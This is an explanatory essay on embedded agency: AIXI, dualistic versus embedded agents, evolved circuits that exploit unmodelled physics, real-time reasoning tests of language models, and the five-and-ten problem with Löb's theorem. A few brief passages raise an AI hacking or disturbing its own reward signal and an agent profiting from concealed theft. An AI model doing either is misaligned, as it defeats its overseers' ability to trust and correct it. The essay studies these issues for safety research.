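# Where decision theory and probability theory break down for embodied agents, and why it matters for AI safety

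## What do decision theory and probability theory assume about an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Probability theory, as used here, describes how unsure the agent should be and how it should revise that as evidence comes in. In both theories, an agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The two work well together on many problems in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence. But they assume that the agent is outside its world and interacts with it only by observing and acting. No real agent fits this description, because every agent, human or artificial, is part of the world.

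### Expected utility and Bayesian updating

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest value. (Philosophers disagree about how to read "given the act", but in easy cases the readings agree.)

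Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a factory site. The short way goes through a gate. It takes 10 minutes if the gate is open and 40 if the gate is shut, because the robot has to turn back. The long way always takes 18 minutes. Let utility be minus the number of minutes, and suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the gate being shut. Then the short way has expected utility 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16 and the long way has −18, so the robot should take the short way. If the probability that the gate is shut were above about 0.27, it should take the long way.

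Now the robot's camera picks up a queue of vans. Vans queue on 60% of the occasions when the gate is shut and on 10% of those when it is open. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$P(\text{shut} \mid \text{queue}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

With that number, the short way comes out at −28, so the long way is better. This is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each one by the probability of what it then saw if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the camera picks up. If the vans are really queuing because a burst pipe blocks both routes, and "burst pipe" was never on the robot's list of hypotheses, updating will not add it.

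The example gives the robot its two routes, its list of hypotheses and its utilities, and assumes that its arithmetic uses no resources. That seems reasonable in a toy problem. Surprisingly, the most general theory of agents anyone has written down makes many of the same assumptions.

### AIXI

That theory is AIXI, an idealised agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole definition in one line. It is easier to read as two, with *e* standing for an observation and its reward taken together:

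$$\text{best } a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, M(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

$$M(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In each cycle *k*, the agent sends an action *a* to the environment, which then sends back an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*, which is a number. The agent's life ends with cycle *m*. The subscript 1:*m* means "from the first cycle to the last".

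In the second line, each *q* is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Given *q* and a sequence of actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow if *q* were true. The condition under the sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the given history, including both what has happened and what the agent is imagining. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight, and a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. *M* is the sum of these weights. The weighting is a quantitative form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Updating is all-or-nothing, since a program drops out if it fails to reproduce what the agent has actually seen. Noisy worlds need no separate treatment, because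 they amount to mixtures of deterministic ones.

The first line multiplies *M* by the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima to the left of that product represent the planning. A sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and a maximum picks the best action after that observation. They have to alternate because the agent will know more when it makes later choices. A chess program looks ahead similarly, but it considers an opponent's replies, while AIXI averages over observations it is uncertain about. The "arg max" returns the best action, whereas "max" would return only its value.

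So AIXI is the delivery robot's calculation without the hand-made parts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier exposition, presents the main idea as a substitution in the Bellman equations, the standard method for planning ahead when the probabilities are known. AIXI replaces the unknown true probabilities with a weighted mixture over all computable environments, built on work by Ray Solomonoff.

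Hutter makes several claims about how good AIXI is, some of them proved. No other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. A variant of AIXI earns as much reward in the long run as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Hutter concedes that some of these notions of optimality are weaker than one would like. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is only "limit-computable", which means that a program can print a series of guesses at the right action that eventually settles, but cannot in general determine when it has settled. Cruder approximations do run, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error without being told the rules. AIXI is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of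 machine intelligence and describes it as theoretically well understood.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what AIXI leaves out. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can be unsure only about which game this is. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself, and nothing that happens on the screen can rewire his brain.

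Emmy is playing real life, so her world contains her. She is much smaller than that world and made of the same material, and the choice she is about to make is an event within it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because agent and world are two separate things connected by inputs and outputs. They call agents like Emmy "embedded". They feel they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well.

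Four assumptions separate the two cases, and each has a definite place in Hutter's formula.

**The agent and the world interact only through fixed channels.** The agent affects the world only through *a*, and the world affects the agent only through *o* and *r*. The agent can therefore treat the world as a function from action sequences to outcomes and choose the sequence with the best outcome. Alexei can do this, but Emmy has no such function. She has one world, in which she will in fact do one thing, and it is unclear what her alternatives are. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises this problem for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, asking how to identify the actions "available" to it and what it means to say what "would happen" if it did something that it is not going to do. Physical agents also affect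 the world, and are affected by it, outside these channels. The delivery robot's motors warm the air and its weight bends the ramp, though neither effect is on its list of actions, and a technician with a cable can access its memory without passing in front of the camera.

Most of the useful guarantees for Bayesian updating require the agent's hypotheses to include the true one from the start, a condition called realizability or "grain of truth". This assumes that a true hypothesis can fit inside the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that if the true process is in the agent's hypothesis class, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities, even in a world where the future does not resemble the past. AIXI meets the condition in any computable world because it considers every computable environment.

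An agent inside the world cannot have enough memory to record the world's exact state. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. If the world consists of those *n* bits and one more, it has twice as many states, so the memory cannot record which one is actual. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compares the capacities of agent and environment in three set-ups. In ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward), the environment usually has a bounded capacity, which a large enough agent could in principle exceed. With AIXI, agent and environment are both unbounded. Only an embedded agent necessarily has less capacity than its environment, however large the agent is.

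An agent may be able to store a short description of a big world, such as laws of physics that might fit on a page, but still be unable to use it to predict the effects of its actions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that working out those effects can take a great deal of computation even when the environment has a short description. Standard probability theory ignores this computation by assuming that the reasoner is, as Soares and Fallenstein put it, "logically omniscient" and knows every consequence of a hypothesis as soon as it considers that hypothesis.

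**The agent need not model itself.** In Hutter's formula for AIXI, the programs *q* predict observations and rewards. They take the agent's actions as input and do not predict them, so a hypothesis about the world is never a hypothesis about the agent (and AIXI could not be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and it is not). Meulemans and colleagues call this "decoupled" agency, in which the agent may have beliefs about other agents in the world but not about itself. Their alternative is an agent that has beliefs about whole "universes" and predicts its own next action along with everything else. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes the same distinction more formally. It separates models of the environment's responses to actions, models of the agent's responses to observations, and models of the joint process that the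 two produce together, and connects only the last with embedded agency.

The omission is harmless for Alexei, but it causes problems when the world contains things that depend on what the agent is like, such as another agent trying to predict it.

**The decision procedure cannot be altered.** No symbol in AIXI's formula stands for this assumption, but the maxima for later cycles depend on it. AIXI calculates the value of an action today by assuming that it will choose every later action, up to cycle *m*, by carrying out the same maximisation perfectly. If a power surge, an engineer or the agent's own clumsiness could change the procedure tomorrow, today's calculation is wrong. The closest the formula can come to representing such a change is a world that stops responding to the agent's actions. The formula also assumes that the procedure uses no resources. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that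 the ideal policy maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account, so thinking for a century reduces the expected reward no more than thinking for a second. Emmy, by contrast, has to think with parts that can wear out, be improved, or begin to serve purposes other than hers.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the complications Emmy faces as four separate problems, and they seem right, because the complications are connected. She can improve herself only because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, and if it does, it is not obvious where her output channel ends.

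### Embodied and embedded

All this applies to more than robots. An *embodied* agent is one realised in a physical thing, while an *embedded* agent is one considered as part of the world it models and acts on. Embodiment is a fact about the thing, and embeddedness depends on how we describe it, so an agent can have one without the other.

Hutter imagines a humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, with AIXI for a brain. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, and its reward depends partly on its battery level and the state of its body. Although the robot has a body, the description is still dualistic, because the brain is still the one-line formula. The battery reading affects the reward, but the description leaves out the fact that the calculation needs the battery's power to keep running. Hutter does raise difficult questions,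 including whether the robot would hack its own reward system, and calls the territory essentially unexplored. He also describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that it interacts with one.

Conversely, an agent can be embedded without limbs, a face or a location that matters. Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate their theory with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so some pattern of cells could be an agent that runs on the same rule as the rest of the grid, with certain cells as its input, others as its memory and others as its output.

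A program on a server is in this position. It is as physical as a robot, since it consists of charges in memory chips, draws power and gives off heat. An operator can copy it, pause it, edit it, or run a second copy beforehand to find out what the first will do. Most of these things are much harder to do to a robot's body, and harder still to do to a person.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the dualistic picture is good enough under a certain condition. Suppose that, over some fixed number of time steps, the only cells that can affect the agent's memory from outside are its input cells. Then the agent interacts with the rest of the grid exactly as a policy (a rule for choosing actions from what has gone before) interacts with an environment it can only partly observe, which is the standard model in reinforcement learning. The standard theory can therefore describe the boundary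 between a physical agent and its world correctly, even though the agent is smaller than its world. The condition is close enough to true for a program that plays chess on a well-run machine, but it is much less clear that it holds for a program whose actions include running commands on the machine that stores it.

### Where the subject came from

Computer scientists noticed the gap in AIXI fairly early, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published an embedded version in 2012. The wider research programme developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda. They observed that a smarter-than-human system would be "embedded within and computed by a complex universe", and asked what problem such a system is solving. They wanted to state the ideal solution before anyone wrote a practical program, much as Claude Shannon's account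 of game trees had done for computer chess. Their questions about reliable agents covered world-models for an agent inside the world, decision theory, uncertainty about the results of computations, and how an agent can reason about successors smarter than itself.

The questions reached a much larger audience through a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on input from attendees and became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Most of the document concerns other topics, such as jobs, liability, autonomous weapons and security. But under long-term research it lists how agents embedded in their environments should reason, along with decisions under limited computing power and correlations between an AI system's behaviour and that of other agents. It claims only that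 solutions "may" make very capable systems more reliable and predictable. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list from the same effort, puts the concern more strongly, mentioning the risk that "shaky foundations" collapse under a powerful system. The signatures are evidence of support for the document as a whole, but only weak evidence that many signatories cared about this item. Demski and Garrabrant later grouped most of these questions under the name "embedded agency", together with the problem of an agent whose own parts work against it.

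## When does being physical change whether an agent succeeds?

Designers can usually ignore the fact that every agent uses power, takes time and gives off heat. A chess program, for example, plays the same moves on a warm day as on a cold one. Sometimes, though, an agent fails because its model leaves out a physical fact. Adding the fact to an ordinary model fixes most of these failures, but not those where the missing fact is what the agent itself is about to conclude.

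### A circuit with working parts outside its wiring diagram

The assumption that an agent and its world interact only through fixed channels looks safest for a digital circuit, because engineers work hard to make it true. They use a clock to keep the parts in step, and they treat every signal as a 0 or 1. Adrian Thompson dropped these precautions in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that anyone can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each cell combines signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits determine what the 100 cells do and how they connect.

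The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components off the chip. The tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error search that keeps recombining and randomly altering its better candidates. It began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best circuit of the first generation put out 5 volts whatever it received. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared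 around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. Next, a program froze cells at constant values and kept each freeze that did not harm performance. By Thompson's count, the remaining circuit had 32 cells. Yet some of the cells that he could not freeze without harm had no path to the output. Freezing the function of one such cell ruined the performance, although none of its neighbours used the result of that function. Two other signals did pass through the cell. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

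The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but faltered when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations produced a perfect score.

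Newer chips of the same model also differ from one another. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same simple oscillator onto four chips of one model, in the same room. It ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They had designed the oscillator by hand, so the test only suggests that an evolved circuit would do worse on a chip it had not evolved on.

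Thompson's circuit is barely an agent, since it has no goals and no model of anything. But an agent that ran on such a chip, had a perfect copy of its own wiring diagram and wanted to save power would switch off every cell with no wired route to the output, and would damage itself. Its diagram would be correct, but it would have wrongly assumed that the parts affect each other only through the wires. That assumption is close enough to true on a conventional processor that programmers seldom have to think about it.

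### An oscillator that was really a radio

Thompson's circuit received its tones through the intended input, but in a later experiment at Sussex, circuits evolved to use an input that nobody had given them. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board that Paul Layzell built, on which a computer can connect transistors in almost any arrangement by opening and closing switches. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors, and used a genetic algorithm to choose the connections.

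Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors, so he had to reward partial success by including the strength of the output in the score, even if the output was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well.

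A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object.

Other circuits on the board also depended on nearby equipment. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to 0 volts, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Others oscillated until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The dualistic picture is safe when outside influences arrive only through the inputs, but this equipment affected the circuits by other routes.

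Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because whoever writes the simulation must list in advance every way the world can affect the device. That seems right about discovering such effects, but the need to list them is less of an obstacle once someone has noticed them. When the researchers added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a plain resistance, the simulated circuit worked. Each surprise was an ordinary fact that the model had left out, although nobody could be sure there were no others.

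### Thinking takes time and power

The circuits did not have to deliberate. When an agent does, it must use a physical device, and the rest of the world keeps changing while that device runs.

Suppose the delivery robot again faces its original 20% chance that the gate is shut. The short way averages 16 minutes (10 if the gate is open, 40 if it is shut), and the long way takes 18. The robot already has camera images from which it could work out whether the gate is shut. A logically omniscient reasoner would know the answer immediately and never have to decide whether to analyze them, but the robot needs four minutes of computing. Once it had the answer, it would take the short way if the gate is open and the long way if not, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 11.6 minutes. Adding the four minutes of computing gives 15.6, so the analysis is just worth doing. If the analysis took five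 minutes, the total would be 16.6, and the robot should skip it and take the short way.

Limited battery power can change the best plan again. Suppose the battery holds 50 watt-hours, the long way needs 45, and the computer draws 100 watts while it analyses images. Four minutes of analysis uses nearly 7 watt-hours, so if the robot then finds that the short way is shut, it no longer has enough charge for the long way. If it skips the analysis and tries the short way, it has a 20% chance of running flat. The only safe plan is to take the long way at once.

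The gate might also open or shut during the analysis. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect language models. They built three games. In *Freeway* the player crosses lanes of traffic, in *Snake* it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and in *Overcooked* it cooks with a partner. Each game moves on one step every time the model has produced a set number of tokens (the word fragments that language models write in). If the model has not chosen a move by then, the snake goes straight on, or the cook stands still. In most tests of language models, the game instead waits for the model to finish reasoning.

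DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, planned several moves at a time. Its scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Tokens per game step | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In one game, R1 planned a sensible route for a snake, but the snake moved while R1 was reasoning, and the outdated plan steered it into a wall. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, averaged 0.39 at every time limit. Wen and colleagues got better results by running both models at once and having V3 choose each move after reading R1's unfinished reasoning. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time limit tightened. The score of a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, collapsed much as R1's did when it reasoned at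 length on the hardest settings.

Tokens are a stand-in for time, so the researchers also ran the games in real time. With one step every six minutes, or about 8,000 tokens at the speed they measured, R1 scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00. Faster hardware would allow more reasoning per step, so the exact limits are a poor guide to other systems. But for those systems too, the same reasoning can be very useful or almost useless, depending on how fast the environment changes.

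Ordinary training recovers much of the loss. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on *Snake* and *Frogger*, another road-crossing game. When they trained it in games that paused while it reasoned, it learned to reason almost flawlessly. On a *Frogger* task it had not met in training, crossing the road and coming back, it made no reasoning errors but won only 49% of games at 400 tokens per step and none at 50, because cars hit it while it was thinking. A version with a hard cap on its reasoning won 97% at 400 tokens but 24% at 50, and it lost by choosing bad moves.

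Schneider and colleagues' own method made three changes. The model trained in games that kept moving, it received new observations while it was reasoning, and its time limit started out generous and shrank. This version won 95% of games at 400 tokens and 69% at 50. They tested one model with 4 billion parameters in two simple games. Their training schedule also requires control over how fast the world moves, which nobody has over real traffic. Still, the improvement came from standard reinforcement learning in a more realistic game, without a new theory of what a good decision is.

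### Damage, memory and a body that disturbs its own sensors

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev et al., 2025), a survey of policy for AI systems with bodies, lists hardware malfunctions among the causes of accidental harm. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving robots' sensors, notes that sensors can also fail while a robot is running. Even a replacement part may behave differently from the original. When the researchers at Sussex swapped the transistors in an evolved oscillator for nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

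An agent that can be damaged cannot assume that an action will have the same effects tomorrow as today. If the delivery robot's left wheel wears down, the command "straight ahead" will make it veer slightly left. Designers usually handle this by treating the wheel's condition as another unknown and estimating it from how far the robot drifts. This works as long as the damage spares the computer that does the estimating. AIXI cannot represent the destruction of its own computer, which is the source of a well-known puzzle about a falling anvil.

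Memory raises a similar difficulty. Bayesian updating assumes that the agent has an exact record of what it has observed, but a robot has only whatever its memory now contains. Suppose its log reads "gate shut", and the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has edited the log. An edited entry is as likely to read "shut" as "open", and an unedited one is always right. Bayes' rule then gives

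$$P(\text{shut} \mid \text{log}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

So the robot can allow for errors in its memory, but the 10% figure it uses to do this is stored in memory too. If the intruder changes it to zero, the robot becomes certain that the gate is shut, and nothing in its arithmetic looks wrong. It would help to keep the figure on a chip that nobody can rewrite, or to add an outside check, because the robot's own reasoning, however careful, starts from the altered number.

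Restoring a system from a backup can also lose physical state that the backup didn't record. One of the evolved oscillators worked when the computer rebuilt it by setting its switches in the original order, but failed when the computer applied the same settings in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed an initial electric charge that only the original order produced. Even a complete list of switch settings would not record that charge.

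A robot's body can also disturb its sensor readings. Suppose the delivery robot steers by a compass, and the current in its motors deflects the needle by up to 12 degrees. When the robot corrects its course, it changes the current, and the needle shifts again. A technician can put the robot on blocks, run the motors at several speeds and record the deflection at each, so that the robot can subtract it. The standard model of a partly observable world already allows an observation to depend on the agent's last action. The problem is harder if the robot can disturb its own reward signal, since it may then gain by doing so.

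### Which failures a better model can repair

The battery was easy to add to the robot's model. With charge in watt-hours and time in hours, the whole addition is one equation:

$$\text{charge}_{\text{after}} = \text{charge}_{\text{before}} - 150\, t_{\text{driving}} - 100\, t_{\text{thinking}}$$

A designer can write this down before the robot starts to reason, and it stays correct whichever route the robot picks. If a designer could do the same for any other fact that a model leaves out, stating it in advance as a number, a probability or a formula that holds whatever the agent concludes, then the model has a gap, and the expected-utility rule works again once someone fills it. The compass, the worn wheel and the oscilloscope all pass this test.

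Adding variables to an agent's model cannot supply the agent's own conclusion in advance. Suppose the robot's model of the site is so detailed that it includes the robot's own computer and program. The model then has an entry for the route that this computer will pick. The robot can't fill in that entry until it finishes its calculation, but the calculation depends on the completed model. The robot could try simulating its own program, but the program now includes that simulation, which would have to include another, and so on.

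The standard theory, like AIXI, treats the agent's action as an input instead of predicting it. This approach works if the agent's reasoning affects the rest of the world only through its action and measurable side effects such as heat and delay. That is why engineers can build good robots without solving any problem in the foundations of decision theory. The approach stops working when something else depends on the agent's conclusion itself, such as a prediction of it or a copy of the agent. It also doesn't help an agent that has to reason about its own future choices, for instance when it is considering rewriting its own program.

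Thinking time is a borderline case. The robot can treat "think for another minute" as an action and weigh its likely benefit against its drawbacks, but working out whether the minute is worthwhile also takes thinking. A designer can end this regress by comparing whole programs, including each one's thinking time, and installing the best. Schneider and colleagues did something like this, since training shaped when their model stopped reasoning. An agent that has to make the comparison itself, as time passes, is in a worse position. Rough estimates of how long its thinking usually takes will often be good enough, but the standard rule does not determine how much effort the agent should put into them.

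The failures in all the experiments above can be repaired. The experiments are good evidence that physical facts can make an agent fail if its designer ignored them, but no evidence that the expected-utility rule itself fails for robots. The evolved circuits suggest that no one will ever list all the gaps, which is a problem for any learning method that assumes the true world is already among the agent's hypotheses.

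| Case | Assumption that breaks | What ordinary modelling can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit depends on cells with no path to its output | Parts affect each other only through the listed connections | Measure the stray effect and add it, once someone has noticed it |
| Bird and Layzell's "oscillator" amplifies radio waves | The world affects the device only through its inputs | Add the radio signal as an input, or shield the board |
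| Cars hit a language model's player while it reasons | The world waits while the agent thinks | Train the model in a world that keeps moving |
| Analysing images drains the robot's battery | Computation uses no resources | Add battery charge to the state |
| A wheel wears down | Actions keep the same effects | Estimate the wheel's condition, if the computer is undamaged |
| Somebody edits the robot's log | The agent has an exact record of the past | Treat the log as fallible evidence, if the edit has not reached the reasoning itself |
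| Motor current deflects the compass | Readings reflect only the outside world | Measure the deflection and subtract it |
| The agent's own conclusion is among the facts it must predict | The agent need not model itself | Leave the choice out of the model, which works only if nothing else depends on the conclusion |

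## Can an agent choose well if it can predict its own choice?

An agent whose model of the world includes its own program can sometimes predict what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong. In this problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should obviously take the $10.

Suppose the agent studies its own program and becomes certain that it will take the $10. To compare the two bills, it also needs the expected utility of taking the $5, and therefore the probability of each outcome given that act. The usual definition of conditional probability gives

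$$P(\text{gain \$5} \mid \text{take \$5}) = \frac{P(\text{gain \$5 and take \$5})}{P(\text{take \$5})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The division is undefined, so the agent cannot put a value on an act it is certain not to take. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program must be certain of what it will do, because its actions follow from the program's code.

This agent at least gets $10. Some agents that look just as sensible take the $5 because they have proved that taking the $10 would get them nothing.

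### A proof that the $10 is worthless

Demski and Garrabrant's example consists of two short programs. *A* is the agent, and *U* is the universe, which returns how much money the agent ends up with. Each program can refer to the other's code.

```
A():  search for proofs of sentences of the form
          "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
          where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
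      if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, when time runs out, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though we would expect no such proof to exist.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed lists of axioms and rules of proof, that are strong enough for arithmetic. If □*P* means "the system proves *P*", Löb's theorem is

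$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, if the system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it proves *P*. So it can prove this implication only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it seems that a good system should be able to prove the implication for every sentence.

Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* returns 5 then *U* returns 5, and if *A* returns 10 then *U* returns 0".

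1. Suppose the system proves *P*.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. *U* then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. So if *P* is provable, it is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the system can go through them itself and prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
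6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Strictly, "provable" has to mean "provable within the agent's time limit", which requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The second half of *P* is a spurious counterfactual, a formally valid but misleading conclusion about what would follow from an action the agent does not take. The agent will not find a mistake by thinking longer, because *P* is true, though only because the agent does not take the $10.

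In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), several readers asked why a mirror-image argument doesn't make the agent take the $10. The agent's program takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of the $5, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. So even if the system proves that the $5 yields nothing and the $10 yields $10, the argument works only if the system can also show that the search finds no proof in favour of the $5. To show this, the system would have to prove that it never proves contradictory things, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself.

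A fairer program would act on the first proof it found about both bills, whichever bill that proof favoured. If the search tries short proofs first, this agent takes the $10, because the straightforward proof takes a couple of lines. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a more complicated universe, even one that provably pays out the same amounts, makes the straightforward proof longer and hardly changes the length of the spurious one. Which bill the agent takes, and so which sentences about its choice are true, would then depend on the order in which the theorem prover tries proofs.

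One commenter objected that the agent makes no error, since nobody programmed it to maximise its money. Demski agreed that it doesn't miscalculate, but called it a bad design that someone could easily write by accident, and said people had seriously proposed something like it. He and Garrabrant use the example because it shows that nobody has a good account of what it means to consider an act one will not take, even when everything else about the world is known. They don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes.

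### Keeping the agent unsure of what it will do

No real agent can be certain of its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. Giving a small positive probability to taking the $5 avoids division by zero, but the resulting expected utility may be useless for making the choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent with damaged circuits would probably fail in other ways too, so the expected utility of going right is very low. If that is the agent's only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path. The spurious proof can also survive the uncertainty, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same argument for the case where it does.

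The agent could instead use epsilon-exploration, which means trying every act with some small probability ε and seeing what happens. This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Garrabrant adds that an agent that cannot be reset will sooner or later try something irreversible, such as switching itself off.

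Exploration also shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only rarely and at random, it might profit, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or may overlook a single lapse. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose settled policy is to steal. An agent that learned about theft from its own random thefts would therefore overestimate how well a policy of stealing would turn out.

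Another fix uses only logic. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. If the proof system is consistent, it can never prove that the agent will leave the $10, because the agent would then take the $10 and make the proved statement false. This blocks the spurious argument because *U*'s code shows that taking the $10 yields $10, so a proof that taking it yields nothing would also prove that the agent leaves it.

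But the rule assumes that the system proves everything that follows from what it has already proved, and a prover with limited time might not. In Garrabrant's example, the prover fails to prove "I take the 5", which would trigger the rule, but proves "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and uses that to complete the argument.

Demski prefers an agent that looks for the proof of the highest payoff and acts on it. If this agent found a spurious proof that an act would pay well, it would take the act and the proof would turn out false, which cannot happen in a sound system. Spurious proofs that an act would pay badly are the dangerous ones, because the agent never takes the act and so never tests them. This agent ignores those proofs as long as it can prove that another act pays better, so it takes the $10. But it does badly on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the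 agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning. By another argument from Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing would lead to disaster, so it doesn't cross, even though its reasoning is consistent.

### Learning about acts one does not take

An agent that cannot prove what its actions lead to might learn it from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) examines this idea using logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and each time takes the bill with the higher expected utility under the market's probabilities.

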